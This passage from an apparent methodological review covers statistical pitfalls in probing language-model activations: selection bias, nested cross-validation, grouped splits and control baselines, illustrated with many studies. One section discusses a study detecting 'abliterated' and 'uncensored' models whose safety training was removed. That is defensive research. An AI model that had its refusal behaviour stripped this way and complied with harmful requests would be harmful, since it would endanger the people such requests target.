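The researchers in these examples used the labels to choose the inputs. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes a milder leak, in which the researcher builds every candidate from training data alone but picks the one that scores best on the validation data and reports that score. Many people who would never select features on the full dataset still choose a penalty or a layer this way.

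Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on random data with no difference between the two classes. They cross-validated a classifier at many parameter settings and recorded the lowest error. That error was below 30 per cent in 38 per cent of the datasets for support vector machines, and in 18.5 per cent for shrunken centroids, a simpler method. On independent test data, the chosen classifiers did no better than chance.

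A small sample doesn't by itself raise the average score, though people have sometimes blamed inflated scores like these on how poorly a few random numbers approximate true randomness. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* ran several validation methods on pure noise. The scores were too good only when some step, such as feature selection, had pooled the test data with the training data. Methods that kept the two separate gave chance results at every sample size.

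Selection bias can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method with more settings to tune has more chances of a lucky score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that this bias is often as large as the real differences between learning algorithms. If researchers tune a new probe carefully but run the baseline at default settings, the reported improvement could come entirely from the tuning.

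### How many choices does a probing study make?

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer, every token position in the fixed text that closes the prompt, and eight penalty strengths. For gpt-oss-20b, with 24 layers and three such positions, that makes 24 × 3 × 8 = 576 candidate probes for each dataset.

Model-level studies can involve even more choices. Suppose a researcher takes activations from 24 layers and pools the tokens in three ways (the last token, the average and the maximum). She computes five statistics of the resulting vectors, such as their length and their effective number of dimensions, and compares each one with four benchmarks. She then has 24 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 1,440 correlations to choose from, each calculated across perhaps only ten models. The benchmarks count as a choice because a statistic that correlates with only one of them is easy to write up as a finding about that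 benchmark.

If a researcher looks at a plot, drops a layer that "looks noisy" and never runs it again, she has still used the outcomes to choose, even though she did it informally. She can safely use a layer from an earlier study of other models, as long as the benchmark scores in her own sample didn't influence the choice.

These 1,440 correlations are far from independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so they tend to give similar scores, and penalties of 1 and 10 often produce nearly the same probe. The best of 1,440 such candidates might do no better by luck than the best of 50 independent ones. But the table above shows that even ten independent tries can raise R² from −0.47 to zero when there are only ten models. A researcher can't work out the effective number of tries from the number of layers, but can measure its effect by rerunning the whole analysis on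 shuffled scores.

The bias is much smaller when there are many validation samples. Suppose 100 probes all have a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and their validation scores vary independently. The best of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 160 validation questions, the standard deviation of each score is 3.4 percentage points, so the best probe scores about 84 per cent. With 1,500 questions, it scores about 78 per cent. Real probes share the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so the true inflation is usually smaller. A wide search therefore adds little bias in item-level studies with thousands of questions, but it can add too much in model-level studies, which have far fewer samples.

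### Nested cross-validation

With too few samples for a separate test set, the usual solution is nested cross-validation. It treats the search for a layer, position and penalty as part of fitting the probe:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation of every candidate on the remaining samples. This is the inner loop.
3. Choose the candidate with the best inner score and refit it on all the remaining samples.
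4. Predict the outer fold with this probe.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and compute the score from the pooled predictions.

To get a probe for later use, the researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 on all the samples. The outer score estimates how well this whole procedure works on new data. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the outer score is not specific to layer 17.

Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning*, calculate that nested cross-validation with ten folds in each loop requires 110 runs of every learning method, since each of the ten outer folds needs ten inner fits and one refit. This is practical for linear probes because the language model is frozen and has to process each prompt only once. With 20 models, 576 candidates and leave-one-out in both loops, a researcher needs 20 × 19 × 576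 = 218,880 inner fits, each on 18 models. If she uses ridge regression, the leverage formula gives all of a candidate's inner errors in an outer fold from one fit, which reduces the total to 20 × 576 = 11,520.

Every step that depends on the data belongs inside the outer loop. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allow an exception for screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance. Repeating such steps in each fold is still safer, since the held-out samples can otherwise influence them.

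Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used nested cross-validation for a different model-level problem, predicting scores on one benchmark from scores on eleven others across 96 configurations of frontier models. Each loop had five folds. Zhu restandardised the scores and recomputed the factors (weighted combinations of benchmarks that summarise a model's abilities) from each outer training set.

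Nested cross-validation can't correct for a choice made after looking at the outer scores, and Zhu made one such choice. The analysis plan didn't specify which of four learning methods to use for the main comparison of three factors with one. Zhu chose ridge regression because it had the lowest outer error. Three factors predicted better than one under ridge regression, but worse under methods based on decision trees. Zhu reports the comparison for all four methods, so readers can see that the conclusion depends on the method.

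It also can't make a good choice out of too little data. Suppose one of the 100 features in the earlier example has a true correlation of 0.7 with the scores and the other 99 are noise. With ten models, the real feature has the highest sample correlation only about a third of the time, because the best of the noise features usually reaches 0.79. With 40 models, it comes out on top about 99 per cent of the time. In a nested analysis of ten models, most folds would therefore choose a noise feature, often a different one each time, and a single unlucky prediction could change the overall score a lot. The result would probably be poor even though a real signal exists. If the chosen layer changes from fold to fold, a researcher should report that too, since it means that the data can't tell her which layer is best. (When neighbouring layers give nearly identical scores, switching between them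 is harmless.)

With so few models, it's often better to search less. If the researcher fixes one layer and one statistic in advance, leave-one-out needs no inner loop and works as described in the previous section. However, the researcher may choose the wrong layer.

### A cheaper correction with the bootstrap

Mnich and colleagues tested an alternative called bootstrap bias correction, which Tsamardinos and colleagues had proposed for choosing a method's settings. The bootstrap means drawing random samples, with replacement, from the data a researcher already has. Applied to probes, the correction works as follows:

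1. Cross-validate every candidate once and store its held-out prediction for every sample.
2. Draw $n$ of the $n$ samples with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Choose the candidate whose stored predictions are best on the samples drawn.
4. Score that candidate on the samples not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the scores.

No probe needs refitting after the first step, so it costs little more than ordinary cross-validation. Mnich and colleagues compared the two corrections on artificial data with 5,000 variables, in a test that included choosing the best of six classifiers. They also computed the naive score, which is the cross-validated AUROC of the chosen classifier with no correction, and the chosen classifier's AUROC on new data:

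| Samples | Naive | Bootstrap correction | Nested | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The two corrections give similar scores, both too low, because cross-validation trains the classifiers on fewer samples and these classifiers were still improving quickly with more. With 200 samples, this lowered the score more than selection bias raised it, so even the naive score was too low. The naive score is unlikely to be too low in a search over hundreds of candidates on ten models, where selection bias is much larger.

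The bootstrap correction has two weaknesses for small probing studies. First, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the data on average. With ten models, that is three or four, far too few for a separate correlation or R² in each round, so pooling the squared errors over all rounds is more sensible. Second, the correction is valid only if each stored prediction was made without using the label it predicts. If a researcher used all the labels to select activation dimensions before step 1, the correction would not remove the resulting bias.

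### Reporting the best probe or the best readout

When there are enough questions, a separate test set is simpler than either correction. Lugoloobi and colleagues made all their choices on validation questions and scored the selected probe once on the test questions. Across 19 combinations of model and dataset, the test score was lower than the validation score in 15, with a median drop of 0.045 in AUROC. Without bias, rises and drops should be about equally common.

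Selection probably doesn't account for all of these drops. For gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning, the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.921 on validation questions to 0.629 on test questions. If the model fails about as often on the 1,195 validation questions as on the test set, it fails on about 80 of them, and the standard deviation of the AUROC is roughly 0.03. Even the best of 576 independent probes would then score only about 0.1 too high on average, much less than the drop of 0.29. The validation and test questions probably also differ in some way, a problem that would have stayed hidden if only validation scores had been reported.

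In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately report a maximum over readouts. A readout is the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Early in training, a probe can sometimes recover the right answer from the activations before the model's own readout favours it, and they wanted to know whether a readout from another checkpoint would do better. For one grammar task with 320 items, they took the activations from each checkpoint, scored all the items with the readouts of the other intermediate checkpoints, and reported the highest accuracy, which they call a "post hoc upper envelope".

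This number is too high as an estimate of how well a particular readout works. If 30 candidate readouts all guessed at random and their errors were independent, the best would score about 56 per cent on average. But He and colleagues use the number to argue that at an early checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, even the best readout was at chance while the probe was close to perfect. Selection bias could only have made that gap look smaller. For a wider set of tasks, they chose the readout on a random half of the items and reported its accuracy on the other half, which avoids the bias but leaves half as many items for the test.

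## What counts as an independent sample when the data are models, checkpoints or prompts?

Nested cross-validation prevents a held-out sample from influencing any modeling choice, but this helps little if the training folds contain a near-copy of that sample. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained on much the same data, and other people publish fine-tuned versions of each. A researcher who collects 20 open models will probably have models from only a few families, and when she leaves one out, others from the same family stay in the training set.

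### Siblings, descendants and checkpoints

Suppose the 20 models come from five families of four, and 80 per cent of the variance in their benchmark scores is between families. Suppose also that the activations reveal which family a model belongs to but nothing else about its ability. A probe with thousands of weights can learn each family's average score, so under leave-one-out it predicts each model's score as the average of the other three in its family. If the scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the probe's expected squared error is $0.2\sigma^2 \times (1 + 1/3) = 0.27\sigma^2$. Always guessing the average of all 20 scores would give $0.83\sigma^2$, so the probe's R² is about 0.68.

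If she leaves out a whole family instead, the probe has no basis for its predictions. It can do no better than predict the average of the other 16 models, so R² is zero or lower. Both scores are correct, but the first estimates how well the probe would do on a fifth model from one of these families, and the second estimates how well it would do on a model from a sixth family.

A fine-tuned model usually resembles its base model even more closely than a model of another size from the same family does, because it starts from the base model's weights. Successive checkpoints of one run can be even more alike. Suppose ten checkpoints score 30, 33, 36 and so on up to 57. Averaging the scores of a checkpoint's two neighbours gives its score exactly, without using any activations. Anything that drifts steadily during training, such as the average length of the activation vectors, would also predict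 the scores well under leave-one-out validation, even if it is unrelated to ability.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family (the intraclass correlation). With $n$ models in families of $m$, the average score has variance

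$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.8 and $n_{\text{eff}} = 20/(1 + 3 \times 0.8) = 5.9$, slightly more than the five families. The average then has a variance of $0.17\sigma^2$, which is why guessing the average had an error of $0.83\sigma^2$ above. Collecting 200 models from the same five families would only raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 6.2.

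This formula is for an average. For the correlation between a useless activation measure and the scores, $\rho$ becomes the product of two intraclass correlations, one for the measure and one for the scores. If the measure varies as much within families as between them, its intraclass correlation is zero and the dependence doesn't reduce the effective sample size. Most activation measures probably don't behave like this, because models in the same family have similar weights. In the extreme case, models in the same family have identical measures and identical scores, so the 20 models count as only five. A useless measure then has a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value 39 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for 20 independent models.

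The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose a researcher generates 500 test questions by putting different numbers into 50 templates, and a probe classifies 75 per cent of them correctly. If the probe tends to be right or wrong on a whole template at once, with $\rho = 0.6$, then $n_{\text{eff}} = 500/(1 + 9 \times 0.6) = 78$, and the standard error is 4.9 percentage points rather than 1.9. A random split adds a second problem, because every template appears in both the training and test sets and the probe can learn which templates the model finds easy. Questions about the same document, or copied from the same source, cause the same problems.

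Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, used a model's activations at one layer to predict how soon an attention sink would form in later layers. In an attention sink, the model directs a large share of its attention to an early token that doesn't matter for its prediction. Each prompt gave them several rows of data, one per layer. Since a prompt's rows all depend on when its sink forms, Yang and Song kept them in the same fold, both in the outer loop and in the inner loop that chose the settings. They also resampled whole prompts, not rows, to get their intervals. In a follow-up on one model, Qwen3, they removed 128 prompts that they had examined in an earlier check. On the other 372, the activations still improved the prediction, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

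### Choosing a grouped split

A grouped split keeps related samples on the same side. Which samples count as related depends on what the probe is for:

| Left out together | Real use it imitates |
| --- | --- |
| One model, with its relatives still in training | Screening a new fine-tuned version of a known model |
| A whole model family | Assessing a model from an unfamiliar developer |
| A training run, with all its checkpoints | Monitoring a new run |
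| All checkpoints or models after some date | Forecasting the rest of a run, or the next generation of models |
| All questions from one template or document | Predicting success on new questions of a familiar kind |
| A whole dataset | Predicting success on a new benchmark |

So ordinary leave-one-out is the right test for screening new versions of models already in the training set, but not for claims about language models in general.

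The inner loop of a nested cross-validation must also group models by family, as the outer loop does. Otherwise it favours the layer or penalty that best distinguishes families. Grouping also makes the estimate noisier, because five families give only about five independent tests, however many models each contains. Different families aren't fully independent either, since most developers train on similar collections of web text.

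A study can describe a model as unseen even though it has close relatives in the training data. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, rather than from activations. When they predicted each of 32 models' scores after training on the other 31, their average error on 27 difficult reasoning tasks was 0.076 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.181 for guessing the average. They then trained on 27 models and tested on two they call "fully held-out", Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-rw-7b, with errors of 0.068 and 0.072.

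However, their list of models includes four from the Qwen3 series and a smaller Falcon model, falcon-rw-1b. Unless they excluded these from the 27, the second test was hardly stricter than the first. Leaving out every Qwen model, then every Falcon model, and so on, would be more informative. The difference between that error and the ordinary leave-one-out error would show how much the method relies on related models.

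### Withholding a whole corpus

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) made this kind of comparison for datasets. They collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay has a level on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. To predict the level, they fitted five kinds of probe to the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

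The probes averaged 0.587 on a held-out random fifth of the essays and 0.379 when each corpus was withheld in turn and used as the test set. The baseline model used only an essay's length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat it by 0.141 on the random split but by only 0.043 on withheld corpora.

They attribute the drop to probes learning features of each corpus, such as its language, topics and rating method, instead of proficiency. This could easily happen with their data. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that only recognises Italian can predict the level of nearly all of them to within one step. In one of the English corpora, only one of 488 essays is below B1.

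Such shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The baseline can't recognise a language or topic directly, yet its score also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the withheld corpora were probably a harder test in other ways too. For five of the nine corpora, withholding the corpus also removed every essay in its language, so the experiment can't distinguish a failure to transfer between languages from a failure to transfer between exams.

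The choice of split also affects which probe looks best. On the random split, the highest score was 0.740, from a small neural network fitted to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.473 on withheld corpora. The highest score there was 0.520, from a linear probe on a model less than a tenth of the size, which had managed only 0.640 on the random split. (All four figures are for the best layer, so they are somewhat too high.)

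Leaving out a smaller group can give a much better result. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan mention, scored essays with probes and left out one essay question at a time. Its probes reached about 0.67, but similar groups of American students had written all the essays.

### Fourteen models, nine of them Llamas

People who publish modified versions of open models often remove the safety training, so the models stop refusing harmful requests. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tries to detect this from activations. The method runs a model on 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the average activations of the harmful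 and harmless prompts, and measures how many standard deviations apart the two groups are along it. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical below 2.0.

Messenger originally set these thresholds on the same 14 models used to test them. Each model's expected label depends on its type: the seven ordinary instruction-tuned models should pass; the two "abliterated" models, whose publishers tried to remove the activation direction associated with refusal, should get a warning; and the two base models and three "uncensored" models should be rated critical. Based on the separations Messenger lists, the original thresholds classify 11 of the 14 models correctly. In leave-one-out testing, which recalculates the thresholds from the other 13 models each time, 10 of 14 (71 per cent) are correct.

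The fall from 11 to 10 is small because the method fits only two thresholds, so it can overfit only a little. The small number of models is a bigger problem. If the 14 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy would run from about 45 to 88 per cent. Always guessing "pass" would be right for 7 of the 14, and a method with a 50 per cent chance of being right on each model would get at least 10 right about 9 per cent of the time.

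The models aren't independent either. Nine derive from Llama models, three from Gemma models, and one each from Qwen and Mistral. Five of the nine are Llama-3.1-8B itself or modified versions of it. An original model and its abliterated version have different labels, so a model's label can't be predicted from its family alone. But the two base models have similar separations (0.48 and 0.69), as do two uncensored models from the Dolphin series (1.32 and 1.38), so leaving out one model of either pair is a weak test while the other stays in the data.

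Whether thresholds set on other model families would work on Llama can't be tested with these data. All five models labelled critical are Llama derivatives, so a leave-one-family-out test that excluded Llama would have no examples from which to set the lower threshold. Messenger acknowledges that the sample contains fewer distinct modification techniques than models, and calls for calibration on an independent set.

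Messenger describes the four errors as "informative rather than random", and compares each with how often the model complied with 20 harmful requests:

| Model | Label | Prediction | Compliance | Messenger's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Pass | Critical | 95% | The label is misleading |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | Warning | Critical | 93% | The label is too lenient |
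| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | Warning | Pass | 100% | A real miss: the direction rotated but the separation survived |
| DarkIdol (uncensored Llama-3.1-8B) | Critical | Pass | 97% | A real miss: behaviour changed but the activations hardly did |

The first two readings are plausible, but counting them as successes would overstate the method's accuracy, because Messenger reconsidered the labels only where the method had failed. Two of the models that the method passed correctly according to their labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, complied with 57 per cent of the harmful requests. If behaviour decides what counts as correct, those two passes are questionable too. The explanation of each of the two real misses is based on only one model, so both explanations need testing on other models modified in the same ways.

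Across the 14 models, separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.55. If the models are independent, the 95 per cent interval is −0.83 to −0.02, so even slight dependence between them could widen the interval to include zero. Messenger also reports intervals for each model's separation, calculated by resampling the 16 pairs of prompts. These measure how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, not how it would vary across other models.

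### Many episodes, one checkpoint

A study can have many test cases but only one sample of the thing it makes a claim about. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) independently reproduces LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. A planner uses these predictions to reach a goal. The environment has two rooms joined by a door. Singh tested whether the planner does worse when the goal is in the other room, since getting through the door may require moving away from the goal.

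The test was unusually careful. Singh matched 110 pairs of episodes by the distance from start to goal, and fixed the list of episodes and the rule for interpreting the result before running any of them. A separate planner that knew the true positions reached every goal, so none of them was impossible. The percentages of goals reached were:

| Checkpoint | Same room | Other room | Difference in points (interval) |
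| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, as pre-registered | 79.1 | 40.0 | 39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) |
| First, with the scale of the actions corrected | 74.5 | 61.8 | 12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) |
| Second | 14.5 | 20.9 | −6.4 (−16.4 to 3.7) |

The first result had a p-value of $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$, but this was only evidence against chance in the choice of episodes. The sample was 110 pairs for a claim about this checkpoint, driven in this way, but only one checkpoint for a claim about LeWorldModel, and more episodes would not have changed that. Singh concludes that effects measured on a single reproduced checkpoint shouldn't be read as properties of the method.

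The second checkpoint doesn't rule out an effect. It reached only 17.7 per cent of the goals overall, and Singh notes that such a low rate could hide a real difference. It also differed from the first in several training settings, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the effect disappear.

Singh also describes a probe that recovered the agent's position from the activations with an R² of 0.99 on held-out frames, even though three trained models did worse than random actions in planning tests. Singh had run those tests in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the environment, whose images looked right to a person but produced activations far from any in the training data. The probe's held-out frames came from the real environment, so the problem could not show up in its score.

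Another of Singh's comparisons has a sample size of three checkpoints, including one released by LeWorldModel's developers. The better a checkpoint predicted the next step, the more often the planner reached nearby goals (78, 84 and 94 per cent). For distant goals, the worst predictor did best, with 54 per cent compared with 12 and 20 for the other two. Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, but even if prediction accuracy were unrelated to planning success, three checkpoints would fall into the expected order one time in six. The two better predictors also saw three frames of context where the other saw one, and Singh points out that three checkpoints aren't enough to separate the effect of context from that of prediction accuracy.

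## How can we tell that a probe reads the model and not just its own training data?

Even with independent samples and nested cross-validation, a probe can predict new cases well and still reveal little about the network. Suppose a model solves most short problems and fails most long ones. Its activations reflect the length of the problem, so a probe can use length to predict success. Counting the words in each problem would predict success equally well.

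A probe can also learn the task itself. If the activations record both numbers in the question "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", a probe with enough training examples can learn to pick the larger one, even if the model never compares them.

Researchers check for these problems by changing one part of the analysis, such as the labels or the activations, and rerunning the rest. If the score barely changes, it didn't depend on the part they changed.

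### Shuffled labels and random features

The simplest control keeps the activations, the folds and the search for a layer and penalty, but assigns the labels to the samples at random. The labels then have no real link to the activations, so a score clearly above chance points to an error in the procedure, such as selecting features outside the folds. (Repeating the shuffle many times turns this check into a significance test.)

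Shuffling the labels also shows what accuracy to expect by chance. In their study of readouts during pretraining, He and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence such as "Katherine can't help" should continue with "herself" or "himself". Its accuracy reached 0.585 on shuffled labels. With the real labels on the untrained network, it was 0.60, which would look like a weak signal if chance were assumed to be 0.5 but is only 0.015 above the shuffled-label score. They don't explain the high score on shuffled labels, but unequal numbers of the two answers could produce it.

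A shuffled-label control can't reveal a leak between related samples, because shuffling also breaks the link between those samples' labels. He and colleagues trained some small models and fitted a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. They sampled 20,000 positions from text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, about 100 per block. They acknowledge that they didn't group the folds by document, so positions from one document could fall in both the training and test sets. A probe could then learn which words a document keeps repeating. The shuffled-label control used the same folds, but it would have scored at chance with or without this leak.

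The leak matters less for their conclusion, which concerns only the order of four training runs tested in the same way. In their main tests on grammar and names, they kept prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names in the same fold.

A stricter version of the control shuffles labels only among similar samples. He et al. used it to test whether the vectors in a model's readout, one per token, distinguish categories of words such as animals. A word's length and frequency might predict its category, so they shuffled labels only among tokens that were similar in length, frequency and several other respects. By step 512 of training, 33 of 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. A researcher who predicts success on a benchmark could likewise shuffle labels only among questions of similar length and topic. If the real score is still clearly higher than the shuffled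 scores, length and topic can't fully explain it.

Another control keeps the labels and folds but replaces each activation vector with a random vector of the same dimension. The plural task in Pythia-6.9B has 320 prompts and 4,096 activation dimensions, so this control shows how much of a probe's score comes from having more dimensions than prompts. It is a weaker check than shuffling the labels, because random vectors lack the clusters and near-duplicates found in real activations.

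### Control tasks

Many early probing studies trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. A probe can do this by memorizing a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without using its role in the sentence. The memorized labels also work on new sentences, because those mostly contain the same words. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem, since "walk" would then get a different label each time and the probe would have no consistent label to memorize.

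Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

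"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports tests of probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word had, and the control task was to predict arbitrary labels. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task and 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. Cutting the hidden units to 10 lowered the network's control accuracy to 80.6 per cent and its real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help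 this network.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also criticise the control task itself in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, because it removes all ambiguity and so is a very different problem from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best possible solution is a lookup table.

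Hewitt and Liang also assumed that only the probe can learn the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. This makes selectivity a better guide for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking networks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations. They argue that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

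The same idea works for predicting capability, with templates and model families in place of words. A researcher with 500 questions from 50 templates can give each template a random label and test whether the probe predicts it on held-out questions. With five families of four models, she can give each family a random score. If the probe can identify families, leave-one-out cross-validation will predict each model's score perfectly from the other three models in its family, giving an R² of 1. The R² she gets on the real scores could then also come entirely from identifying families.

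### An untrained copy of the network

An untrained copy of the network has the same architecture and processes the same prompts, but its weights are random. If a probe on the copy scores as well as a probe on the trained network, the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything in training.

This control changes the interpretation of some of He and colleagues' results. They measured the accuracy of probes on Pythia-6.9B before and after training, and the accuracy of the model's own choice between two answers:

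| What the probe predicts | Probe, untrained | Probe, trained | Model's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the subject is plural ("The keys to the cabinet") | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the probe is perfect while the model is often wrong. This isn't good evidence of hidden ability, because a similar probe on random weights is right 86 per cent of the time. The prompts use numbers from 2 to 99 in 1,000 pairs, so each number appears in about 20 pairs. Both orders of a pair are in the same fold, but other pairs with the same numbers remain in the training data. A linear probe can therefore learn a value for each number and subtract one from the other. He et al. conclude that these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison. It would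 be better to test the probe on numbers that don't appear in its training data.

The first row is better evidence, because the untrained score is low. (This is the grammar task on which the probe was far ahead of the model's own readout early in training.)

Untrained networks can also hide a real difference. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and compared linear probes on the results (percentages):

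| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than a probe on a network with random weights. But words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on information about the sentence. Zhang and Bowman, cited by Hewitt and Liang, found that probes on trained networks clearly beat probes on untrained ones when they had fewer training examples. With plenty of examples, a probe can learn a label for almost every word, which helps it on either network.

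### A classifier that reads only the prompt

The most direct way to test whether the prompt's text is enough to predict the answer is to fit a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and folds as the probe. He and colleagues used the presence or count of each token in the prompt. This classifier stayed near chance on the plural task because they held out both forms of each noun together. A classifier tested on "keys" had therefore never seen "key" or "keys" in training, and the other words were the same for singular and plural subjects.

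That rules out a memorised list of words, but the answer may still be recoverable from the text. For example, a rule that checks for a final "s" would find most English plurals. A text baseline with poorly chosen features can miss such cues, which makes the activations look more informative than they are.

Word counts fail on the other two tasks because each prompt has a partner with the same words in a different order and the opposite answer. Probes on the untrained copy of the network, which preserves some information about word order, still achieve much of the original probes' score. A researcher who used only the word-count baseline would miss this and conclude that the original probes had found something the network learned.

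If a probe predicts a model's success on a benchmark, a good text baseline might use each question's length, topic and wording. Those features can't explain the probe's gain over the baseline, but the gain may still come from a better representation of the question rather than from anything specific to the model. A further check is to predict the model's success from another model's activations. If this works equally well, the original probe may still be useful, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the model has information about its own abilities.

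### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a very large number of locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem. Probes and several other methods produce plausible findings even on randomly initialised networks.

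Its remedy is to test every finding against a stated alternative. For a probe, this could be that the score needs only the architecture and the input. The researcher randomises the weights $B$ times, repeats the full analysis on each random network, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one. With $B = 100$, at most four can do so if $p$ is to be below 0.05.

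*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes predicted whether 1,000 film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes easily beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

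The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after passing through the random layers. The trained network's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is the spread among random networks, which score very similarly, so even a modest gain in R² can amount to many standard deviations.

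### How much can a random network rule out?

The salmon comparison is imperfect because a dead fish receives no information from the photographs, while a random network does process the text. If a review contains "awful", the average of the network's activations still carries a trace of that word, and a probe can learn to associate it with negative reviews. The probe's score on a random network is therefore a baseline to subtract from its score on the trained model, rather than a refutation of the probe's result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes of its own results that layers that fail the test may still contain information about parts of speech.

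A probe can also fail the test because the test is too weak to detect a real difference. In the film reviews, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers but did not become significant, so a test on a larger sample might have detected it. The result covers only what a linear probe can read from averaged activations, so it doesn't show whether BERT can recognise a negative review.

The choice of alternative also matters. Keeping the trained word vectors, as in the test on place names, isolates what the layers add to them. Randomising these vectors too would measure the effect of all the training, and would probably make the gain look larger. A researcher could also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained checkpoint. She should choose the option that matches her claim, and report it.

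For item-level prediction, the labels still come from the trained model, since an untrained copy can't solve anything. Suppose a probe on the trained model's activations has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe on the untrained copy's activations has 0.75. Someone who only wants to send hard questions to a stronger model can use either probe, but only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the model's learned representations predict its failures.

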